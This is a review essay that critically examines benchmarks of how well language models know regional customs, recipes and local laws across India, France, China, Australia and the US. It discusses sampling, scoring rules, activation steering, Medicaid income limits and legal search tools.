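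The result also depends on what counts as the same custom. When asked which fabrics are auspicious for celebrations, participants in the North, West and Centre said silk, while those in the South said silk and cotton. The researchers counted this as disagreement. GPT-4o had first compared the answers under a looser rule that required only one shared element, and human annotators overruled it on about a quarter of the five-region comparisons.

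A bigger problem is that five people are a very small sample. In their instructions to GPT-4 for choosing topics, the researchers described shared knowledge as something on which at least 70 per cent of a group agrees. Suppose exactly 70 per cent of the people in a region follow a custom. The chance that at least four of five randomly chosen people follow it is

5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.53

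So a custom that just meets the researchers' standard has about a 53 per cent chance of getting a consensus answer in any one region. If 70 per cent of people follow it in every region, the chance that all five regions record it is 0.53⁵, or about 4 per cent. A custom that 90 per cent of people follow everywhere has about a 65 per cent chance of being included in the 132. The 39.4 per cent therefore describes questions on which people within each region are nearly unanimous, and we can't tell whether the remaining questions would show more or less agreement between regions.

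Small samples can also make regions look different when they aren't. If 60 per cent of people in every region followed one custom and 40 per cent followed another, a region would get a consensus answer 42 per cent of the time. About a fifth of those answers would be the less common custom. This matters mostly for comparisons of two regions, since a question this evenly split would rarely get a consensus answer in all five regions.

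East India had a consensus answer on 276 questions and West India on 354. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the East is more diverse, but because the same five people answered every question, a single Eastern participant with unusual habits could lower agreement throughout. They recruited participants through a website, which they acknowledge may favour English speakers who are often online over rural Indians.

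The breakdown by topic needs similar care. All five regions agreed on 22.6 per cent of the traffic questions but only 1.8 per cent (2 of 109) of those about festivals and rituals. These percentages include questions on which some region had no consensus answer, so the festival figure mixes disagreement between regions with disagreement within them. On the same basis, the figure for the whole benchmark would be 52 out of 515, or 10 per cent. The traffic questions also include matters of law, such as whether cars may have tinted windows, on which all five regions agreed.

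INDICA shows that some everyday Indian customs differ by region, but not that most do. When asked about games at harvest festivals, for example, participants in the South named the bull-taming contest *jallikattu*, while those in Central India named kite flying.

### How well models know them

To test for knowledge gaps, Madhusudan and colleagues named the region in each question and asked for a one-sentence answer. They put all 1,630 questions 30 times each to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok-4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-VL. Gemini 3 Flash then marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. On a sample of 200 answers, its marks matched human annotators' 87 to 88 per cent of the time.

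The models were fully correct on between 13.4 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash) and 20.9 per cent (Qwen3-VL) of answers. Partly correct answers earned half a point. GPT-5.2, for example, was fully correct on 18.6 per cent and partly correct on 67.6 per cent, so its overall score was

18.6 + 0.5 × 67.6 = 52.4 per cent

The other seven scored between 49.5 and 52.6 per cent. The models therefore score very low on the first measure and about half on the second. But both measures depend on an unusual rule that the marker was to give only half credit to an answer with facts missing from the consensus answer, even if those facts were true. When the researchers checked 100 of Claude's partly correct answers, 89 included too much, one included too little and ten did both.

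In one case, the consensus answer was that pupils stay in the same classroom while teachers move. One model's answer included this but added that pupils in some secondary schools move for specialised subjects, and it got half a point. Many readers would prefer the longer answer. Some other additions look less harmless. Asked what behaviour is disrespectful while a teacher in West India is speaking, participants said talking to other students. Llama's answer was interrupting, making eye contact, or crossing one's arms and legs. The researchers classified this as saying too much, though it arguably misses the participants' answer altogether.

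If every Claude answer whose only fault was extra information counted as correct, the model's fully correct share would rise from 14 to about 81 per cent (14.1 + 0.89 × 75.3). The true figure is somewhere in between, depending on how many of the additions are true. How additions are scored has less effect on the share of answers marked incorrect, which was fairly low, at 10.6 to 17.8 per cent across the eight models.

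Even a low error rate wouldn't prove that the models know regional customs. Any two regions share at least 60 per cent of their consensus answers, so a model that always described North Indian customs would often be right about other regions. A stricter test would score only the questions on which regions differ. The share of fully correct answers differed by only three to five percentage points between regions, which Madhusudan and colleagues take as a sign that the models know all five only superficially.

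### Which part of India models assume

To test which region models assume by default, Madhusudan and colleagues used the 79 questions that had at least three different consensus answers. They offered these answers as options and asked the models about "Indian cultural practices" without naming a region. If a model chose "bangles" as the gift for new parents, the South got a point, while "clothes" gave the East and West half a point each. Each model answered every question 30 times, with the options in random order. A model choosing at random would give each region about a fifth of the points.

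For all eight models, Central India (24.7 to 28.8 per cent of the points) and North India (22.4 to 26.1 per cent) got the largest shares. The South got slightly less than a fifth, the East 13.3 to 18.9 per cent and the West 12.9 to 17.7 per cent. Yet the models were almost as accurate on the East and West when the question named them, so on this benchmark a lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the tilt towards Central and North India.

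The statistical evidence for this default is weaker than it looks. Madhusudan and colleagues used a chi-square test, which measures how far actual counts depart from expected ones, and found that chance was a very unlikely explanation for any model's choices. But the test treated the 30 runs of each question as separate cases. If a model gives the same answer every time, 30 runs provide no more evidence than one. The statistic for the most skewed model, Qwen3-VL, would then fall from 209 to 7, below the 9.5 needed for significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The models' answers probably varied somewhat, which would put the correct figure between 7 and 209. All eight models lean the same way, which is some reassurance, but they all answered the same 79 questions.

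The models may also have favoured Northern and Central customs because those customs were more widespread. Suppose the North and Centre share a custom while the South and East each have their own. A model choosing at random among the three customs would pick the shared one a third of the time. With the point split between them, the North and Centre would each get a sixth of a point on average. A model that always picks the most widespread custom would give them half a point each. Since North and Central India agreed with each other more than any other pair, favouring widespread customs could by itself produce some of the skew. When a question asks only about India, the most widespread custom is a defensible answer.

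Still, a user in Kolkata who doesn't name a region would get the wrong custom more often than a user in Bhopal. Whether the model favours Central India or the majority makes little difference to the Kolkata user.

### Documented facts in France and the United States

*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists three earlier benchmarks on subnational knowledge. BertaQA compares models' knowledge of Basque topics with their knowledge of global ones, IndoCulture covers eleven Indonesian provinces, and SaudiCulture covers regions of Saudi Arabia. CARTE has 3,132 multiple-choice questions about France's 13 European regions, on topics such as history, the economy, the environment and local traditions.

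Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from documents that the researchers chose from public collections. Two volunteers checked a quarter of its drafts and found 89 per cent of them correct. Claude Opus 5 screened the rest, using the volunteers' verdicts as a guide. Reviewers then rechecked 190 questions that nearly every model got wrong, and removed 41. Each question has four possible answers plus "I don't know". The wrong answers often come from other French regions, so general knowledge of the country helps less than it does on INDICA.

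Almeida Carneiro and colleagues tested 32 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 1 and 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The best, the French model Luciole-23B-Instruct, answered about 76 per cent of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the researchers accessed through Google's servers, got about 95 per cent right, but they warn that familiar phrasing may have helped it because an earlier Gemini wrote the questions. The Chinese models GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash did not have this advantage and still got 85 to 87 per cent.

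The gap was much larger on the hardest questions, those that fewer than 40 per cent of the 32 models answered correctly. No open-weight model in the main group got more than 41 per cent of these right. The larger or newer models got most of them right, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at about 89 per cent and the GLM models at 62 to 70 per cent.

Average accuracy across the 32 models was twelve points higher for the best-known region than for the least-known. Luciole-23B got 82 per cent on Hauts-de-France, in the north, but only 65 per cent on Centre-Val de Loire, south of Paris. On questions about France as a whole it got 89 per cent. However, each region has its own questions, and those about Centre-Val de Loire may be harder.

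*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested models' knowledge of much smaller places, with 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. About 6,100 of the questions come from the census and other official records. OpenAI's o3 wrote the rest from local newspapers and the Reddit forums of towns and counties. One question asks when a programme began monitoring the Sperry Glacier in Montana (2005). Others ask for figures such as a county's median household income, and an answer to these counts as correct only if it is within 2 per cent of the true value.

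The researchers tested eleven models and retested two of them with web search, for a total of thirteen set-ups. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on non-numerical questions, at 52.5 per cent, and the small Qwen3-8B scored lowest, at 22.9 per cent. No model scored above 12.8 per cent on numerical questions without search.

Web search did not consistently help. On the non-numerical questions, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 56.8 per cent but lowered GPT-4.1 from 47.0 to 35.6 per cent. On the numerical questions, it left Gemini at 12.8 per cent and raised GPT-4.1 from 6.2 to 15.5 per cent. Gao and colleagues point out that search engines index many local sources poorly, and suggest that models differ in how well they filter what they find.

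They conclude that the architecture of current models is unsuited to local knowledge. The numerical results are weak evidence for this. Few residents could state their county's median income to within 2 per cent, and a model that could look the figure up reliably wouldn't need to remember it. The failure of search is more worrying, but the evidence for it comes from two models released in 2025.

### Why the scores are so far apart

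*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for comparing models across languages, distinguishes two kinds of regional knowledge. Region-anchored knowledge, such as major historical events, concerns one region but is widely recorded. Region-embedded knowledge also has a fixed answer, but a model can usually learn it only from specialised regional sources or texts in the local language. Many CARTE questions seem closer to region-anchored knowledge because they come from institutional documents. Only 544 CARTE questions fall under culture, traditions and society. The newspaper and forum questions in LocalBench are mostly region-embedded.

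The customs in INDICA fit neither description well, because they have no fixed answer. In INDICA, an answer is treated as correct if at least four out of five people gave it, and another five might have answered differently. Customs may also be rarer in writing. A regional government will publish the tonnage of its main port, but few people have reason to write down that guests in North India pat their stomachs to show they are full.

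Scores also depend on the form of the answer. CARTE is multiple choice, so a model can gain marks by guessing. If it can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses among the four real options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4. Luciole's 76 per cent then corresponds to answering about two thirds of the questions without guessing. INDICA and LocalBench require models to produce the answer unaided, and a model that can't do that may still recognise it among CARTE's options.

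Larger models did much better on CARTE, where a tenfold increase in parameters came with a gain of about 28 percentage points. On LocalBench, size soon stopped helping. Within the Qwen3 family, the score on non-numerical questions rose from 22.9 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 27.5 per cent at 14 billion, but was 27.3 per cent at 235 billion. The two benchmarks may differ because larger models retain more of their training text, which helps with facts that appear on hundreds of pages but not with facts the text never contained. On INDICA, models from eight companies scored within 3.1 points of each other, though the penalty for extra detail may have hidden real differences.

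The results of the three benchmarks are therefore consistent. Recent large models know many documented facts about regions, and smaller models know far fewer. How much any of them know about unwritten customs is still uncertain.

### Whether the knowledge is missing or unexpressed

Veselovsky and colleagues argue that models often fail to use knowledge they have, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean the knowledge is missing. Their evidence is about countries and languages, not regions within a country.

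The researchers used questions with two options, one American and one local to Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. Some asked for a likely first name or city, and others were about customs and culture more generally. They asked each question in the local language without naming a country. Then they asked it in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The gap between the two settings is

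gap = share of local answers (English, country named) − share of local answers (local language, no country named)

The seven models tested were GPT-4o, Aya Expanse 8B, two sizes of Gemma 2 and three versions of Llama 3.1. For GPT-4o, the gap ranged from 7 percentage points for Turkey to 15 for Bangladesh. The gap averaged 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Adding one local word to the prompt cut the smaller Gemma's gap for France from 34 points to 9.

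The gap reflects more than unexpressed knowledge. Since the two settings differ in language as well as context, a model that reads Bengali poorly will have a gap even if it fully uses its knowledge. This may partly explain the largest gap, 68 points for Aya Expanse in Bengali. GPT-4o also declined to answer 64 per cent of the city questions and 32 per cent of the name questions without cultural context. Under the formula above, a refusal counts against the model, although refusing to guess where someone lives is arguably better than assuming America.

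Veselovsky and colleagues then tried to draw out the knowledge without changing the prompt, using a technique called activation steering. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, known as activations. The researchers recorded these for the smaller Gemma on two sets of prompts: ones that named a country and led the model to choose the local answer, and the same prompts without the country, where it chose the other one. Subtracting one average from the other gives a steering vector:

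*v* = average activations with the country named − average activations without it

While the model answers a new question, they add a multiple of this vector to the activations *h* at one layer, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. The number α sets the strength. These are the shares of local answers that resulted, in per cent:

| Questions | No country named | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
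| Cities | 46.6 | 87.3 | 100.0 |
| First names | 55.2 | 73.4 | 91.4 |
| CulturalBench, an existing benchmark | 74.2 | 79.3 | 88.2 |
| Cultural questions written by OpenAI's o1-preview | 48.4 | 61.4 | 84.4 |

Steering closed about three quarters of the gap between the two prompts for cities and half for names, but only a little over a third for the two sets of cultural questions. A vector made from the name questions alone worked better on cities (89.6 per cent), so it must encode something more general than names.

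That something could be little more than "not American", since one of the two options was always American. In an earlier version of the paper, Veselovsky and colleagues averaged the vectors of every country except the one they were testing, and this average still raised the share of local answers. For Russia, the share rose from 55 to 69 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when the prompt named the country. The average vector also helped when the options came from several countries, so avoiding the American answer can't fully explain the gain. But a vector that Russia shares with Turkey and France is unlikely to help a model tell Bengal from Kerala.

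Naming the country was more accurate than steering, but it made the model's writing less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts and scored how similar the stories were in meaning, with higher scores for more similar ones. When the prompts named a country, the score rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for the smaller Gemma and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. Steering produced scores in between. Gemma's Turkish stories, for example, scored 0.396 with no country named, 0.411 with steering and 0.434 with the country named.

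These differences are small, and some of the added similarity is harmless, because stories set in Turkey will share Turkish names and places. But they point to a risk in telling users to name their region. An Uplander in Belmere who adds "Upland" to a prompt gets the right kind of wedding, but it may have the same orchard and dumplings that every other Uplander gets.

Steering has worked less well elsewhere. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried it on Qwen and Aya models, using everyday cultural questions about many countries. The largest improvement for any combination of language and place was 1.5 percentage points, and some combinations got worse. They made their vectors from ordinary sentences in each language, so the result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one. Steering by language is limited, though, because places that share a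 language often had to share a vector. Al Ghussin and colleagues note that this leaves out regional variation within a language.

Models can also infer where a user lives but fail to use that information in their answers. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested this with conversations that ranged from giving no hint of the user's country to stating it outright ("I am from..."). Many of the questions were about currencies or units of temperature or distance, which have one standard answer per country. Getting models to infer a user's region may therefore not be enough to make their answers fit that region.

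### From national defaults to regional ones

When a prompt names no country, models usually behave as if the user were American. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the activations of a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model with and without a country in the prompt. Naming the United States changed the activations less than naming any of the other 74 countries tested. The more a country's name changed the activations, the more it improved the model's answers. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) had models rate behaviour in 150 everyday situations. When no society was named, each model's ratings resembled the ratings it gave for the United States.

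Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) report an apparent exception in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* They asked eight models questions in 24 languages, such as what values shape family life, and told them to choose a place. The models most often chose a country where the language of the prompt is official. Among other countries, Japan and the United States came up most, and most of the models chose Japan more often than the United States. But a model can pick Japan as an example without assuming that the user is Japanese. The models were also fairly old and mostly small, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. For regions, the stage of training at which the preference arises may matter more. Its first clear signs appeared after supervised fine-tuning, not in pretraining, so the amount of text about a place can't be the only cause of such preferences.

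*Location Not Found* (2026) found that when several places share a language, models favour the one with the most people. If the same holds within countries, a model would assume a Belmerian wedding was on the Coast because more people live there, even if Uplanders had written most of the web pages about weddings. Madhusudan and colleagues instead expect models to favour the region with the most text. The two explanations are hard to separate wherever the most populous region also has the most text.

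For India, a small change to INDICA would help show whether a model defaults to certain regions or lacks knowledge of the others. Madhusudan and colleagues named the region in the free-answer questions but not in the multiple-choice ones, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Researchers could instead ask a model the same 79 multiple-choice questions twice, once with "In East India" and once without. If adding those words made the model choose the Eastern answer nearly every time, the problem would be its default. If they made little difference, the model would either lack the knowledge or fail to use it even when told the region.

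## Recipes and local law

Researchers can check recipes and legal rules more easily than most customs. They can compare a recipe's ingredients with what local cooks use, and look up the rules that governments publish. Mistakes are harder to define in recipes than in legal rules, because a state's cooks can make the same stew in many ways, while the state has only one income limit for a benefit at any given time.

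### Measuring a recipe by its ingredients

Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026), in *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, compare a new recipe with a set of reference recipes using two shares:

- overlap = share of the new recipe's ingredients that also appear in the reference recipes
- preservation = share of the reference recipes' ingredients that also appear in the new recipe

The result depends on whose recipes serve as the reference. Suppose Belmere has a national dish, Founders' stew. Coasters make it from onions, potatoes, white fish and cream, while Uplanders use onions, potatoes, smoked pork and sour cabbage. A model that merges the two versions produces a stew with six ingredients, in which the cabbage would probably curdle the cream. Nobody in either region cooks it. This is how it scores next to a real Coast stew:

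| Recipe | Reference recipes | Overlap | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged stew | All of Belmere | 6/6 = 100% | 6/6 = 100% |
| Coast stew | All of Belmere | 4/4 = 100% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Merged stew | Coast only | 4/6 = 67% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Coast stew | Coast only | 4/4 = 100% | 4/4 = 100% |

When there is one reference set for the whole country, the merged stew scores higher than the real one. A model could also go wrong by keeping only the ingredients found in more than half of Belmere's recipes. If each region's share of the recipes matches its share of the population, this rule always produces the Coast stew, because 60 per cent of Belmerians live on the Coast.

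Overlap and preservation also count onions as heavily as smoked pork, although only the pork reveals the region. TF-IDF, a weighting method from text search, corrects for this. In its simplest form, the weight of an ingredient in a cuisine is

weight = how often the cuisine uses it × log(number of cuisines / number of cuisines that use it)

Both Belmerian cuisines use onions, so onions get a weight of log(2/2) = 0. Fish, cream, pork and cabbage each get a weight of log 2 in the one cuisine that uses them. Researchers can compare a recipe's weights with a cuisine's using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if no ingredient has a nonzero weight in both. A Coast stew scores 1 for the Coast and 0 for the Uplands, and the merged stew scores 0.71 for each.

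The first difficulty with real regions is finding a fair set of recipes. *Analysis of food pairing in regional cuisines of India* (2015) used an Indian cookery website with 1,013 Punjabi recipes but only 126 from Rajasthan. The Punjabi recipes contained more ingredients in total (152 against 78), but a set eight times as large probably would anyway. The categories are also uneven. "South Indian" covers several states, while Jain food follows religious rules and has no single region.

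### Jamaican couscous

Carichon and colleagues applied these measures to countries, so their results are only indirect evidence about regions. They started with human recipes for 500 dishes, with versions from 130 countries in all and an average of 19 countries per dish. They then asked eight models for the same versions, such as a Jamaican version of Moroccan couscous. The models were Llama 3 70B, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 (both 27B), Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 30B, Phi-4-multimodal, Orion-14B and Falcon-40B. They varied the wording, for example by asking for a "creative" or an "authentic" version, and collected about 1.3 million usable recipes.

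They first tested whether a recipe's text differs more from the original when the two countries are culturally further apart. They compared texts using several scores based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use each word with the same frequency and grows as those frequencies diverge. They measured the distance between countries by values, language, religion and geography. Human recipes differed more from the originals as distance grew. On the two scores where this pattern was strongest, it mostly disappeared or reversed in the models' recipes.

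One of those two scores is the share of original recipes that lie further than a set distance from the new one. It averaged above 0.9 for six of the eight models whatever the wording, and above 0.99 for both Qwen models. Scores this close to the maximum have little room to rise with cultural distance. The result therefore shows that the models' recipes were unlike human ones, but it is weaker evidence about how the models handled near and distant cultures.

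Carichon and colleagues compared ingredients using TF-IDF and found that human versions of a dish stayed closest to its country of origin, while the models' versions moved towards the country named in the prompt. In their example, a human cook's Jamaican couscous balances Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients, but the model's is mostly Jamaican. The model exaggerates the difference between the countries instead of blending their cuisines, though this is a defensible reading of a request for "a Jamaican version".

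The models are harder to defend when they were asked for a dish from its own country. The six models that followed instructions well kept only 67 to 72 per cent of the original ingredients for Middle Eastern dishes. Carichon and colleagues suggest that places with less data or more distinctive ingredients lose the most, but the same six models kept 83 to 87 per cent for the Caribbean, more than for Europe. The researchers also note that the models often used generic ingredients, with "salt to taste" in 30 per cent of recipes, onion in 27 per cent and garlic in 23 per cent. Cooks in most countries use onions, so we can't tell whether these rates are unusual without the same count for human recipes.

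When the prompt didn't say where a dish came from, 25 to 50 per cent of recipe titles named the wrong country, and 15 to 40 per cent did so even when the prompt named the country. Models often labelled Taiwanese and Japanese dishes Chinese, and Tunisian ones Moroccan. If models make similar mistakes within countries, they would credit dishes from less famous regions to more famous neighbours.

The researchers set a strong penalty on repeating words, which may have made the models look worse. The penalty discourages a model from naming an ingredient again after listing it, which could partly explain why some models used fewer than 20 per cent of their listed ingredients in the cooking instructions. It may also have pushed the models towards unusual words.

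### Regional dishes

Existing tests of regional food mostly measure whether models can recognise dishes. *FoodieQA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 14 Chinese cuisines with questions about photographs and dish names. Its opening example is hotpot, which means mutton in a copper pot in Beijing, beef in coastal Chaoshan, and a broth with chillies and numbing peppercorns in Sichuan and Chongqing. The researchers asked local people for photographs that had never been online, so that models couldn't have seen them in training.

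Qwen2-7B, a small model, beat the human average of 56 per cent on the text questions. But the human annotators came from different parts of China and often had to guess about unfamiliar food from other provinces. They got 86 per cent right on the questions they felt able to answer, which implies that they got about a third of the rest right. On questions that required comparing photographs, people got 92 per cent right, GPT-4o got 86 per cent, and the best open-weight model got 51 per cent.

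*CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether models can match Chinese dishes to their regional cuisines. Eight models were given photographs of a dish, or of the steps in cooking it, and chose from four of 16 cuisines. Accuracy ranged from 38 per cent for Gemma 4 26B to 56 per cent for Kimi K2.6 and Claude 4.6. Given only the dish's name, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 were right 67 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 51 to 60 per cent from a photograph of the finished dish. They had some of the knowledge but couldn't always connect it to what a dish looked like. A majority vote of human annotators was right 69 per cent of the time on the pictures, and the annotators often disagreed, which suggests that many dishes don't clearly belong to one cuisine.

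Models identified 78 per cent of Sichuan dishes but only 19 per cent of those from Anhui, in eastern China. Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to appearance, since red chilli oil is easier to spot than slow-braised ham. They regard the models' errors as close to random guessing, but guessing among four options would give 25 per cent for Anhui, which is more than the models scored. The models may have answered "Sichuan" too often, which would raise their score on Sichuan dishes and lower it on others. To check, the researchers would have to report how often the models wrongly answered "Sichuan".

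*SANSKRITI* (2025) reports that models generally struggled with questions about Indian cuisines, costumes and art. In a separate comparison by state, they did worse on north-eastern states such as Sikkim and Tripura than on Delhi or Maharashtra.

None of these researchers asked a model to write a regional recipe. They could test whether models merge regional versions by requesting recipes for Beijing, Chaoshan and Chongqing hotpot many times each and comparing each batch with recipes from local cooks. A single mixed recipe would prove little, because people mix regional styles too. Someone from Chongqing who moves to Beijing may well put mutton in a chilli broth, and others may come to like it. Presenting that mixture as traditional Beijing hotpot would be an error, and the model would be flattening regional variation if it kept giving the same recipe for all three places.

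### Right number, wrong state

Income limits can't be mixed in this way. Each state sets its own limit, which applies even if most residents believe it is something else. If one state covers people earning up to 200 per cent of the poverty level and its neighbour covers people earning up to 300 per cent, an answer of 250 per cent is wrong in both. Giving one state's limit for the other is just as wrong.

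In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) used questions about Medicaid to test how often models make this second mistake. Medicaid is the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, and each state sets its own income limits. Feng asked for the limits for pregnancy, infants and parents in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, for a total of 153 items. Every question named the state, so a wrong answer reflects a knowledge gap rather than a default assumption about which state was meant. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered each question twice, without search and with little or no reasoning beforehand.

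On the pregnancy and infant limits, the models were right 48 to 68 per cent of the time. On the parent limit, Claude was right 21 per cent of the time and GPT 28 per cent. Feng then compared each wrong number with several possible sources, in this order:

1. the same state's limit under another reporting convention (some tables include a standard five-point income allowance and others leave it out)
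2. the same state's limit in an earlier edition of the official data book, back to 2018
3. a common federal figure (100, 133 or 138 per cent)
4. another state's current limit, with or without the allowance

A wrong answer counted as another state's value only if none of the first three explanations fitted and the model gave the same number both times. GPT-5.6 Sol gave such answers on 25 of the 153 items and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 10. For example, GPT gave New York's limit of 405 per cent when asked about infants in New Mexico.

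The order matters because a wrong number can easily match some state's limit by chance. Each of the three limits has 30 to 36 different values across the country. Adding or removing the allowance could turn 36 values into as many as 72. If a model guessed at random from 200 whole numbers that included all these values, up to 36 per cent of its guesses would match a state's limit.

The wrong answer may also once have been right. Claude gave Oklahoma's limit for parents as 41 per cent, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's own in 2018. Someone who compared the answer only with current limits would blame Iowa. Feng repeated the count with stricter and looser checks:

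| Explanations ruled out first | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 37 |
| The other convention and some earlier editions | 32 | 16 |
| The other convention and every edition since 2018 (main result) | 25 | 10 |
| Also every other number listed for that state | 15 | 8 |

The loosest check therefore finds three to five times as many substitutions as the strictest (47/15 = 3.1 and 37/8 = 4.6). Even the 15 and 8 that remain may include coincidences. Feng also tested whether a value that a model correctly gave for one state turned up as its answer for others, which would suggest that it was applying facts about one state to another. The test found no significant evidence of this, but it could easily have missed it because only 35 states had a value that no other state shared.

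The difference between the two models (25 against 10) is also less clear than it appears. GPT repeated its answer on 93 per cent of items and Claude on 77 per cent, so the count left out more of Claude's errors as inconsistent. Counting every item where either answer gave another state's value raises the totals to 34 for GPT and 27 for Claude, a difference that chance could explain.

On the parent limit, the models gave outdated figures more often than other states' figures. Claude gave an outdated limit on 12 items and another state's limit on 3, while GPT gave an outdated limit on 13 and another state's on 4. Fixing these errors requires accounting for the date as well as the state.

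### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

Feng's questions all have numerical answers. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested models on the kind of legal problems people describe online. They rewrote 100 Reddit posts about housing, work, family, crime and traffic to remove any clues to location. They then told three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) that the events had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and asked each for an answer, the relevant legal provision and a summary of that provision. Lawyers checked each summary against the provision's text.

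The summaries contained an error 45 per cent of the time for Los Angeles, 55 per cent for London and 61 per cent for Sydney. Some errors were minor, such as citing the wrong subsection, but major errors occurred in 24, 37 and 46 per cent of cases respectively.

These differences are between cities in three countries. The only evidence about regions within a country comes from Sydney, where some of the relevant law is federal and some is New South Wales law. When models cited the federal Fair Work Act, they were wrong 39 per cent of the time. They cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act 32 times and were wrong every time. Curran and colleagues take this as a sign that models may do worse on the law of smaller jurisdictions.

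However, the two acts also differ in subject. Housing had the highest error rate across the three cities and employment the lowest, so some of the gap may come from subject rather than state law. State law is not always harder for the models, since they did best in Los Angeles, where they mostly cited California's state codes. California has 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million, so there may be more text about Californian law. A better test would put the same tenancy questions to models for every Australian state.

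### Which law a chatbot assumes

Real users often don't say where they live. *LUCid* (2026), a study of personalised answers, found that models given no information about the user mostly answered location-sensitive questions as if the user lived in the United States or another Western country, without asking or pointing out the ambiguity.

A model's instructions partly determine how firmly it commits to one country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models on 60 topics, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese and under three sets of instructions, for a total of 2,520 answers. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat. When told to give a single answer, they assumed American law in 74.5 per cent of English answers and Chinese law in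 53.3 per cent of Chinese answers.

With no added instructions, the four American models assumed American law in only 29 per cent of their English answers. In most of the rest, they compared several countries or kept to general principles. But the prompts gave just a topic, which tends to produce an overview. A tenant who asks a specific question, such as how long a landlord can keep a deposit, may get a more definite answer.

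Models sometimes mention American law alongside the local rule rather than in place of it. *Location Not Found* covered laws, dates and measurements, and included questions in 11 languages other than English. In 17.5 per cent of responses, models gave a correct local answer and added the American one unprompted. In 6.5 per cent, they gave only the American one.

Neither study shows which region models assume within a country. Wang and Suresh gave every answer based on American law the same label, whether the rule was federal or Californian. An answer describing California's unemployment insurance rules would therefore be labeled American, even though it could be wrong for most Americans.

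### Asking, stating the assumption or looking the rule up

A chatbot can avoid a wrong default by asking where the user is. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and Huang, 2025) describes a system that has users select a location before it gives legal advice, then asks about other missing facts. Wang and Suresh recommend asking when a question clearly depends on local rules, but warn that constant questions are tiresome and can burden newcomers who don't know the legal terms. Someone who lives in one state and works in another may need to name both.

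Stating the assumption takes less effort from the user. "You can buy beer at 18" is wrong for a teenager in Ontario, but "In Quebec, you can buy beer at 18" gives them a reason to check their own province's rule. Wang and Suresh suggest putting the scope at the start of the answer. This works only if readers notice the scope and realise that the rule varies.

Neither remedy helps if the model has the rule wrong. Feng named the state every time, and the two models still got most of the parent limits wrong. Repeating the question can reveal some errors, since Curran and colleagues found that answers a model repeated more consistently were wrong less often. But GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same wrong number twice on 62 of Feng's 153 items.

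The remaining option is to look the rule up, which works only as well as the search tool. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) introduced a test that turns each table cell in an official comparison of state unemployment insurance laws into a question about a named state, such as whether claimants there can have income tax withheld from their benefits. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that search state statutes on 1,647 yes-or-no questions of this kind. Westlaw AI got 58 per cent right, Lexis+ AI 64 per cent and STARA, a research tool that some of the team had helped develop, 83 per cent. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50 per cent.

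The two commercial tools made opposite errors. Westlaw AI answered yes far too often. For example, it treated laws on deducting child support from unemployment benefits as permission to deduct food-stamp debts. Lexis+ AI found only 29 per cent of the rules in the official table. Its answers to 12 of 24 questions changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66 to 83 per cent. Someone who needs the law of one state may therefore get better results than the fifty-state scores suggest.

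As in Feng's study, the reference set was part of the problem. Initially, 181 of the rules STARA found counted as errors because they weren't in a table compiled by government lawyers. When the researchers read the statutes, they found that 135 of these rules did exist and the lawyers had missed them. Correcting the table raised STARA's score to 92 per cent. That figure isn't comparable with the commercial tools' 58 and 64 per cent, because the team didn't recheck all of those tools' answers in the same way.

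Only two of STARA's 181 apparent errors came from citing the wrong state. Most of the genuine errors were misinterpretations, often involving old provisions that remain in the code but no longer apply to new claims. Looking up the law can therefore nearly eliminate confusion between states if the tool searches the right state's statutes. It is slower, taking about four minutes per state for one of STARA's questions. It also depends on good sources, and web search didn't consistently help models with the county facts in LocalBench.

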